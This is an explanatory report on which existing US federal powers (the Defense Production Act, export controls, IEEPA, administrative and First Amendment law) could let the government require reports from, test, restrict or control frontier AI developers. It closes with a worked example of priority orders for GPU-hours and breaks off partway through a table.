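# Which US federal powers could govern frontier AI, and which are missing

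## The six functions and what counts as legal authority

In the summer of 2026, the United States had no general federal statute on the most capable artificial intelligence systems, although several proposals were before Congress. Officials who wanted to act on AI developers therefore turned to laws that Congress had written for other purposes, such as military production, exports, foreign emergencies and government purchasing. How far those laws apply to AI developers is a question of legal authority, meaning a power that the Constitution or a statute gives to the President or an agency.

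A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chatbot or coding assistant that a customer uses runs on model weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are a computer file, so a thief or a careless employee can copy them like any other file.

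A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces the weights. It uses compute, meaning the chips, data centers and processing time that developers need to train and run models. Chips and data centers are bulky, costly and fixed in place, so officials can find them. To act before a dangerous model exists, a government has to target the compute or the training run. After the run, it has to deal with the weights and the people who can access them.

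### Six things a government might need to do

The mildest function is to require reports. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began making developers report their safety test results, under an executive order President Biden signed the previous October. This example comes from Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization.

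Compelling tests goes further than requiring reports. Officials with this power can make a developer run a particular test or open an unreleased model to government testers. A developer that hands over the results of tests it chose to run is only reporting. A clear example of compulsion would be an order to deliver a model for examination a month before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a similar period of examination before release, but only for developers that volunteer.

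Restricting exports means keeping a model, its weights or the chips behind it from foreign countries or foreign persons. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans, until the department lifted the restriction on June 30. An act that performs one function in law can thus have the practical effect of another, so legal function and practical effect need separate treatment.

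Halting a training run means stopping a computation already under way or forbidding one that a developer has planned. For example, officials could order a developer to suspend a run until they had examined the partly trained model. Bullock and colleagues discuss pauses mainly as agreements that developers might make among themselves.

Securing weights means making a developer protect them against theft, for instance by setting rules on who may enter the rooms that house them and how the company must encrypt them. The government has so far offered help. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026, told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. That work could include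 shared information, joint testing and technical support.

The last function, taking control, ranges from dictating the terms on which a developer supplies its model to running its computers. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial production for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. As a LawAI commentary on the meeting points out, the authority the DPA gave him depended entirely on what he was demanding.

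### The instruments, from statute to voluntary agreement

An official can force a company to do something only if a provision of the Constitution or of an act of Congress authorizes it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, for example, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act.

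Congress often gives a power to the President and leaves him to decide which agency will use it. In 2012, President Obama delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has historically used it, mostly to survey industries that matter to defense. Some powers stay with the President. He must make certain findings himself before the government can spend money under Title III of the DPA, which subsidizes production. Congress gives other powers directly to an agency, as it did with the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power over unfair and deceptive business practices. These assignments determine which agency may legally act, and that agency might not be the one with the technical staff.

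An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) describes two things that such an order can do: announce policy goals, and direct officials and agencies. The paper discusses President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 against state AI laws. The President could not preempt those laws by executive order, so he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue the states, the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous, and agencies to look for grant money that they might lawfully withhold. He also asked two advisers for a legislative proposal, which has no legal effect until Congress enacts it. The officials who received these instructions had to carry them out with powers they already held, or ask Congress for new ones.

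The same reasoning applies when the target is a company. If the President orders the Commerce Department to collect test results from a developer and the developer refuses, government lawyers would have to show a court a statute or constitutional grant of power that obliges the developer to comply. They could not rely on the executive order itself, because its legal basis is what is in dispute. Commerce could have made the demand without the order if a statute already obliged the developer to comply and gave the department the power to ask, while an order with no such authority behind it would not change the developer's legal obligations. Orders are still useful for setting priorities, assigning work across agencies and warning an industry of what is coming, but they are easy to undo. President Biden issued his order on AI on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20,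 2025. The order's reporting requirement appears to have rested on Section 705, which did not depend on the order.

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the President invoked "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute. This mattered little because he was asking agencies to design a voluntary framework. Section 3(c) forbids reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law and requires them to carry out the order consistently with applicable law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two Anthropic models ten days later without contradicting the order. The order neither gave the department that power nor took it away, and whatever authority the department had came from export law.

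A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a statute, and it binds everyone it describes. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, issues a final version and waits thirty days before the rule takes effect. A proposal creates no duty, so cloud companies did not have to comply when BIS proposed in January 2024 that they report foreign customers who might be training powerful models. Agencies can sometimes shorten this process, as BIS did in October 2023 when it announced a rule against chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit under earlier export limits. BIS waived the thirty-day wait, and the rule took effect within days. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper in favor of licensing models, treats the ordinary procedure as too slow for the technology's pace and recommends that Congress exempt a licensing scheme from notice and comment.

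An order to a single company is faster still. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a new rule. According to the LawAI memo, the letter covered exports of certain chips to China and Russia, took effect immediately, and was based on the bureau's belief that there was a risk of military use. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issued under a statute, authorize such letters. A company that wants to fight a letter can challenge the letter itself, the regulations, or the statute.

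Voluntary agreements are at the weak end of legal authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing results. A statute can give a voluntary agreement some legal effect. Under section 708 of the DPA, companies that act under a voluntary agreement approved by the President gain a defense against antitrust suits, but no company has to join.

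Companies may not be entirely free to refuse. After the June letter to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its model GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks and attributes the framework's force to the threat of immediate export controls. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says in a 2026 commentary that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic.

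These observers are probably right about the pressure, but it does not give the government the power to approve models. A request backed by a threat has only as much force as the statute that would carry out the threat. A developer willing to fight a long court case, or with no foreign users to lose, might test that. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, had the same worry. S&P Global reported that he praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward.

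### Five questions and three grades

What a statute is worth for governing frontier AI depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What triggers it? Some powers are always available. Others wait for an event or a declaration. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute on economic sanctions, requires the President to declare an emergency that originates at least in substantial part outside the United States.

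2. Whom does it reach? IEEPA covers transactions with a foreign element. A condition in a federal contract covers companies that accept the contract. The hardest case for any statute is a purely domestic developer that takes no federal money and does not consent.

3. What act does it permit or forbid? A power to demand records differs from a power to stop a machine. Critics of President Biden's reporting order objected that the DPA concerns production and not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found the objection legally dubious as applied to reports, but the distinction between making a company produce and making it stop carries more weight when an agency wants to forbid something.

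4. What penalty backs it? A developer that breaks a funding condition risks its funding. One that declines to join a voluntary framework risks nothing in law. The FTC has gone further in some privacy and data security cases, where its settlements made companies delete models that they had built from illegally collected data.

5. How fast does it work, and who can review it? A letter can bind a company on the day it arrives. A statute that sends the government to court for an injunction puts a judge in the way before anything happens. Review can also leave the law unsettled for months. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction while a panel of the appeals court in Washington declined to halt the restrictions, MeriTalk reported.

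The second question rules out more statutes than the others because many federal powers over technology depend on a border crossing, a contract or a signature.

This report gives each statute one of three grades for each function. A statute is "usable now" if its words cover the act, an agency already holds the power and has a procedure for using it, and past use is close enough that a court would not find the new use strange. It is "arguable" if a competent government lawyer could defend the reading in good faith but would have to ask a court to accept something new, or if the agency would first have to write a regulation. The grade is "none" if no plausible reading covers the act. The same statute can receive different grades for different functions. Section 705, for example, may support a demand for information but not the seizure of a data center. If every statute grades "none" for a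 function when applied to a domestic developer that does not consent, that function is a gap that only Congress can fill.

### The published inventories

The federal government has never compiled a full list of its powers over AI, so outsiders have taken on that work. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to review their authorities, and in 2020 the White House budget office told them to identify the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail, according to Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group.

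The LawAI memo of July 2024 comes closest to a catalog for frontier models. Bullock and colleagues measured each authority against a regime they call AI Oversight, which aims to track and license the hardware for frontier systems, track and license the creation of those systems, and license their dissemination. Eleven sections cover the authorities in descending order of relevance, from the DPA and export controls down to the program that regulates dangerous pathogens. Each section gives a rough estimate of how likely the government was to use the authority for oversight. The estimates are in words because Bullock and colleagues did not want percentages to suggest more confidence than they had.

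The memo also deliberately includes powers that the government would probably never use, that would help only indirectly, or that would meet serious legal challenge. An entry in it is therefore weak evidence that a power exists. The estimates are also limited, since they predict what officials will do, not whether courts would uphold it. Bullock and colleagues reasonably declined to estimate the outcome of lawsuits because too much would depend on how an agency implemented the authority.

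They answer "no" to the question of whether existing authorities can deliver AI Oversight, for two reasons. As a legal matter, they think old statutes alone are unlikely to support a complete and effective regime. As a matter of good government, they hold that the executive should almost never create a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress. A reader can accept the first reason and reject the second. Their answer doesn't settle whether existing authorities cover each of the six functions, because licensing every frontier model is a far larger undertaking than obtaining a report from one developer, and the three goals leave out the protection of weights inside a company and the running of the company itself.

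The survey by Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues is broader and less focused on frontier AI. It offers more than 80 recommendations in five chapters, on the White House, the Department of Labor, the Department of Education, the housing regulators and the financial regulators. Most of these bodies govern what a bank, landlord or employer does with AI. Only the White House chapter comes close to addressing AI developers, through tools that include grants, contracts, the DPA and IEEPA, and the Center for American Progress presents even those as a start to discussion. The survey has no chapter on the Commerce Department, which administers export controls and holds the section 705 power, but notes that the department was already exploring its authorities. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues do not claim that the survey is complete, and they did not analyze litigation risk. They wrote before June 2024, when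 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, the doctrine that had courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they expected the Court to narrow or overturn it.

A third work from that summer, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), explains why a survey by sector tends to miss frontier developers. Its method is to start from an industry, find the agency in charge, and compare that agency's powers with the uses of AI there. Corrigan and colleagues tried this on commercial aviation and found that the Federal Aviation Administration's powers broadly suffice, though its procedures for testing software and training staff need work. But they concede that some systems, such as general-purpose chatbots, may fall under no particular agency. A frontier model before release is in that position because it does not yet belong to any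 industry and so has no industry regulator.

Later publications are narrower. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reviewed three statutes, the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, and concluded in May 2026 that the President lacks authority to make developers submit models for vetting. They call their review preliminary, and they dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act in a few lines, so their article is better evidence on the DPA. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that no agency can require a license for a model and that Congress would have to grant the power. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service published analyses of Executive Order 14409 and of the government's disputes with Anthropic. In the first, it asked whether Congress should keep relying on voluntary participation or require tests of certain models before release.

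*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) instead surveyed 24 experts, who rated eleven kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years and placed mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising options. Their judgments concern politics and desirability more than what current law allows.

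None of the later works replaces the LawAI memo as a catalog, but both 2024 inventories predate the events that matter most, including Hegseth's threat, Executive Order 14409 and the export restriction on Anthropic's models. Some of the memo's entries are also out of date. Bullock and colleagues counted the DPA's information power and IEEPA as already in use for AI oversight, but both uses drew on the order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Export controls had until then mainly restricted hardware. Bullock and colleagues thought that these controls could "in theory" reach the creation and spread of models, and the Commerce Department applied them to two models in June 2026.

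## How courts test a new use of an old statute

When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it applied export law to something Congress had not mentioned when writing that law. A developer that objects to such an order can ask a federal court to set it aside. The court will ask whether Congress granted the power, whether the agency used it properly, and whether the Constitution forbids the result even so. The government's chances are much better on some of these questions than on others.

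### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine gave the government an advantage on the first question. If a statute was silent or ambiguous on the disputed point, a judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge thought another reading was better.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the precedent that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The National Marine Fisheries Service had ordered owners of herring boats off New England to pay up to $710 a day for observers on board. Congress had named three groups that must pay for observers, and these boats were not among them. One appeals court found the statute unclear enough on this point to defer to the agency, and a second also ruled for the agency under *Chevron*. Six justices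 held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies act, requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law," so judges must interpret statutes themselves.

Since June 2024, a judge can uphold an agency's reading of an unclear statute only if it is the best reading, whereas previously it only had to be reasonable. This matters for AI because a lawyer defending a new use of an old statute usually relies on a gap or a broad word.

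Courts still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it since, or if the agency reasoned it out carefully. A new application to AI will rarely have that history. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations, so an order that treats online access to a model as an export breaks with the department's own practice.

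Broad wording helps an agency defend a new use of an old statute. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court told judges to respect a delegation of authority from Congress, while checking that the agency stays within it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act looks like such a delegation because it depends on what the President considers necessary, but a judge would still decide what counts as administering or enforcing the Act.

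Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the regulation is truly ambiguous, but not to a new reading that takes companies by surprise. Disputes over export letters are likely to depend on this rule, because many of the contested words are in regulations, not the statute.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims powers of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just the best reading of a broad phrase. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency relied on those words for a plan to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. According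 to the O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking West Virginia v. EPA and Its Impact on Health Policy*, Chief Justice Roberts called the provision vague and rarely used, and doubted that the agency had the expertise for the choices involved. The word "system" could have covered the plan, but the Court required clearer authorization. It used the same reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers.

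In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices who hold that the doctrine applies only when three conditions are all met: the claimed power is new, it would transform the official's role, and it has great economic and political significance. Requiring every developer to obtain a license before training a model would meet all three, because no agency has claimed such a power and it would turn an office that polices exports or surveys factories into the regulator of a large domestic industry. A single demand for test results from a handful of developers would probably not meet them. The June letter is harder to classify. Commerce already licensed exports and wrote to only one company, but its theory of what counts as an export was new.

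The justices also disagree about what "clear" means. Justice Barrett has compared the problem to parents who give a babysitter a credit card and say to make sure the children have fun. A two-day trip to an amusement park fits those words, but most people would think the parents hadn't authorized it. In her view, context can establish authority as well as rule it out, so a history of similar uses would help the government. Justice Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a firmer rule that requires specific language because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Sarinsky believes at least five justices side with Barrett, although his count depends partly on whose earlier opinions the Chief Justice quoted.

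For AI, the more important disagreement is over whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President in foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had argued that the doctrine did not apply because Congress had delegated the power "to the president, not an agency," as The New Republic quotes it, in a field where the President has expertise and constitutional authority of his own.

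Justice Kavanaugh, with Justices Thomas and Alito, accepted the part about foreign affairs. He reasoned that the doctrine rests partly on a guess about what Congress meant, and that Congress has delegated foreign affairs powers in broad terms since the founding and generally intends to. He concluded that courts should give those terms their ordinary meaning. A 2026 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, supports his view with evidence that early Congresses often delegated the regulation of foreign commerce to the President.

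Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, since an emergency can be a pretext for taking power from Congress. He also refused to make one for foreign affairs in that case, because the power to impose peacetime tariffs belongs to Congress alone. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs. Gorsuch wrote separately that the doctrine may apply less strongly where the President has overlapping powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. But he thought Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs was far too broad, since climate change and a pandemic are also international problems.

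Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result as Roberts by ordinary interpretation, so only three justices applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. A developer that challenges an export order therefore cannot count on a majority to apply it, though the importers who challenged the tariffs won without one. The doctrine has more support in domestic cases, such as a challenge to a government order that an American company stop training a model for American customers. The three dissenters accept it in such cases, as do Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, which makes six. Government lawyers thus have good reason to present an AI measure as foreign policy, and developers to present the same measure as domestic regulation.

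The argument that the doctrine doesn't apply to the President himself looks weaker. Roberts required a President to show clear authorization from Congress, and Gorsuch would relax that requirement only where the Constitution gives the President power of his own. It is hard to find such power over a private company's computers, particularly since *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills.

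### Reasons, notice and comment

An agency that has the power to act must still follow the APA, which requires it to publish a proposed rule and take comments unless the rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States." An agency can also skip comments for good cause, which usually means urgency. Courts do not accept every international connection as a foreign affairs function. In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that immigration rules should qualify only if public comment would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences." A rule about tests on models that Americans build and use would be hard to defend under the foreign affairs exemption, although the military exemption might cover a rule about models that the armed forces depend on.

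Neither exemption excuses an agency from giving reasons. A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious," and the leading case on those words is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without seriously considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice follows from the facts.

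Commerce's letter to Anthropic would have trouble meeting that standard. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models served. A developer that wins on this ground may gain little, because the court normally sends the decision back and the agency can adopt the same policy again with a better explanation.

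Some statutes rule out even this kind of challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing a President's decision to block a foreign investment. And since *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), courts do not treat the President as an "agency," so they cannot review his own decisions under the APA. A challenger can usually still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their statutory authority. The second claim succeeds only when the overreach is plain, which favors the government in a close case about a new technology.

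### Code, weights and free speech

Even when Congress has granted a power, the First Amendment may forbid officials to use it against speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the State Department classed encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the version programmers write and read. He argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government veto over speech before it takes place. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. A district court ruled for him in 1996, as did a Ninth Circuit panel in 1999.

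Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use these cases to separate the parts of an AI system. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, read and discuss much as Bernstein's colleagues discussed Snuffle. They think it likely does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one at a time and the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer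 executes, and write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection. This overstates the ruling, because the panel limited its holding to source code and left object code undecided.

There are several replies to the functional argument, some of which Mark and Scher raise themselves. One is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court could find it hard to separate regulation of the function from regulation of the expression. Another relies on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, and a user who loses access to a model might claim a similar right to read its output. A third is that a developer that publishes its weights so other researchers can study them is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do.

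The functional argument is therefore strongest for rules on weights that stay inside a company. Rules on locks, encryption and staff access would restrict hardly any expression, and an order to halt a computation would take effect before there was anything to publish. The argument is weakest for a ban on releasing weights to the public.

Even if weights are speech, courts can uphold limits on them. Courts apply a moderate standard to rules that do not depend on what the speaker says. Since *Bernstein*, they have often upheld limits on software based on what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech. Rules aimed at content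 face a much stricter standard. The government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Mark and Scher expect some safety tests to face this stricter standard, because testing for biological weapons instructions requires examining what a model writes.

Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship, officials who license speech must decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and the applicant must have access to a court. Officials also need clear standards. An unannounced letter to one company provides few of these safeguards. The Supreme Court has exempted licensing schemes that ignore content from the *Freedman* procedures, so whether they apply to a model license would depend largely on whether a judge saw it as a rule about dangerous tools or about dangerous text.

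### Deference on facts

Courts defer to the executive far more readily on how dangerous something is than on what a statute means. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an aid group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on that teaching. It accepted the government's judgment that any help frees an organization's resources for violence, and it did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect the same reasoning to help a regulator who fears that a model could spread biological weapons, though they suspect that some judges would find the loss of human control over AI too abstract. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court again gave substantial respect to the government's predictions about national security, though in that case Congress had passed a law specifically to address the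 threat.

Courts have been less willing to let officials stop a publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to block newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Officials could seldom prove that publishing a model would cause such damage when they have only estimated its dangers.

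A court's deference to an agency on facts does not give the agency a power that Congress has not granted. A judge could accept that a model would help criminals attack hospital networks and still hold that Congress had given no one the power to keep it off the market.

### Orders that work before a court rules

These doctrines have no effect until somebody sues, and a developer may have strong reasons not to. Willful violations of export controls can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison. A company that wants quick relief has to persuade a judge that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. Meanwhile, it has to deal with the same officials on other matters.

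Anthropic complied with the June letter at once, although the letter's legal basis was, as the Harvard Law Review essay put it, "novel and uncertain." A lawsuit against the order followed on June 23. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, so the government could argue that a court had nothing left to decide.

A case without a live dispute is moot, and federal courts must dismiss it. Courts make exceptions when a defendant stops the challenged conduct only to escape judgment, and when a type of dispute always ends too soon for a court to decide it but the same challenger can expect to face it again. A developer might qualify for the second exception, since it will release more models. It would still have to pay for the lawsuit and lose some goodwill to get a ruling on an order that no longer binds it.

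Much of this law remains unsettled because the government changed course before courts could give a final ruling. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide again. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it. After six months in force, President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers had faced no lawsuit that Bullock and colleagues knew of, and President Trump later rescinded the order behind it.

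An order with a weak legal basis can therefore still work if it only needs to last days or weeks, for example to delay a release or keep a new model from foreign users while officials examine it. A permanent licensing scheme or a takeover of a developer's computers would last long enough for a court to rule on its legality, and would cost the developer enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

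## Priority orders, allocation and funding under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry toward military needs. Lawyers often turn to it for AI because it can bind a purely domestic company without its consent. Congress repealed four of the Act's seven original titles in 2009, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023). One of them, Title II, had let the government requisition private property.

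Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain. Title I lets the President put defense orders ahead of private ones and control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the section 705 power to gather information and the authority for voluntary agreements. President Trump invoked that authority for munitions in 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

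### "National defense" and the expiry date

The President can use Title I for whatever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," so its scope depends largely on what national defense means. The definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, assistance to foreign nations, and directly related activities. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003.

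The Commerce Department's regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*) count computer systems as critical infrastructure if their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A program to protect hospital networks from AI-assisted hacking would easily fit that definition. The interagency committee that coordinates Title I has also issued guidance that officials may use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Bullock and colleagues point out that researchers have linked frontier models to all four.

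The definition is narrower than it looks because it covers only programs. Under the regulations, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine that a program needs support before an agency can place priority orders for it. A project to defend the power grid against an AI model could count as a program, but fear of what the model might do does not.

Most of the Act's powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the change from the earlier September 30 deadline. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities the law extended.

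The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. On January 8, 1991, during the first lapse, the President delegated to Commerce a separate power, under the Selective Service Act and related statutes, to prioritize orders. That power does not expire with the DPA, so the armed forces could keep some priority if Congress missed the December deadline, but civilian agencies would have less to rely on.

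In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer extension, to 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, that bill (H.R. 7688) would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If the bill became law, an official would need a declaration before using the power on an AI developer.

### How a rated order works

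Under section 101 of Title I, codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, the President may require a company to perform a defense contract before any other contract. He may also require a company to accept the contract if he finds that company capable of doing the work. The Commerce Department runs the system and has authorized other agencies, including the Defense Department, to place these contracts, known as rated orders.

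Priority orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. A DO order outranks every unrated order, and a DX order outranks both. Each priority order also carries a symbol for the program that needs the goods, so DO-A7 marks a DO order for defense electronics. The agency has to give a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count.

The supplier must accept the order and fill it ahead of lower-ranked work, and it may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. Under the 2014 text of the rules, it has fifteen working days to answer a DO order and ten to answer a DX order. It must use rated orders to buy what it needs to fill the order, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) the rating passes from contractor to subcontractor throughout the supply chain. A cloud company that lacked the chips to fill a rated order could therefore place a rated order with the chipmaker.

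A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. A schedule full of unrated orders does not justify refusing the date. The supplier may also refuse the order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if it does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. Commerce can direct otherwise in each of these cases, and its directives outrank even a DX order.

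The exception for a company's own use could matter a lot to frontier developers, which keep some models and computing clusters for internal work. A developer that has never sold access to an unreleased model has grounds to refuse a rated order for it. Once the developer starts selling access, the rules require it to accept rated orders up to the amount it sold over the previous two years.

Section 103 makes it a crime to willfully disobey an order under Title I, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large company, but executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

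Under the Act, a supplier that fails a private customer because it was filling a rated order owes that customer no damages or penalties, as Route Fifty explained in *Federal Contract Law* (2001). Under section 707, this protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier that doubts an order's legality therefore takes a greater risk by refusing it than by filling it.

### An example with computing time

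Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models. One GPU running for an hour supplies one GPU-hour, so the provider can sell 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and it has sold them all. An AI developer has 6,000 GPUs for a training run, various businesses share 3,000, and a defense contractor has 1,000 under an earlier DO order.

The Defense Department now places a DO order for 1.44 million GPU-hours in that month, enough to keep 2,000 GPUs busy throughout. Commerce's definition of an "item" includes services, so the order can cover rented computing. The provider cannot refuse the order on the grounds that it is sold out, because unrated customers hold nine-tenths of its capacity. It must displace some of them, but not the contractor, because a new DO order cannot interfere with a DO order the provider has already accepted.

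The rules do not rank unrated customers, so the provider can choose among them as far as its private contracts allow. If it takes all 2,000 GPUs from the AI developer, and training speed scales with the number of chips, the developer would complete two-thirds of the month's planned work and need about ten more days with all its GPUs to finish the rest. The developer could not recover damages from the provider for the delay.

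The provider would have to refuse a DO order for 9,500 GPUs that month because filling it would take 500 from the contractor. It would also have to offer the earliest date it could fill the order. The provider would fill a DX order of the same size, and the contractor would lose half its capacity.

| Customer | Rating | Original sales (million GPU-hours) | After a DO order for 1.44 million | After a DX order for 6.84 million |
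|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | None | 4.32 | 2.88 | 0 |
| Businesses | None | 2.16 | 2.16 | 0 |
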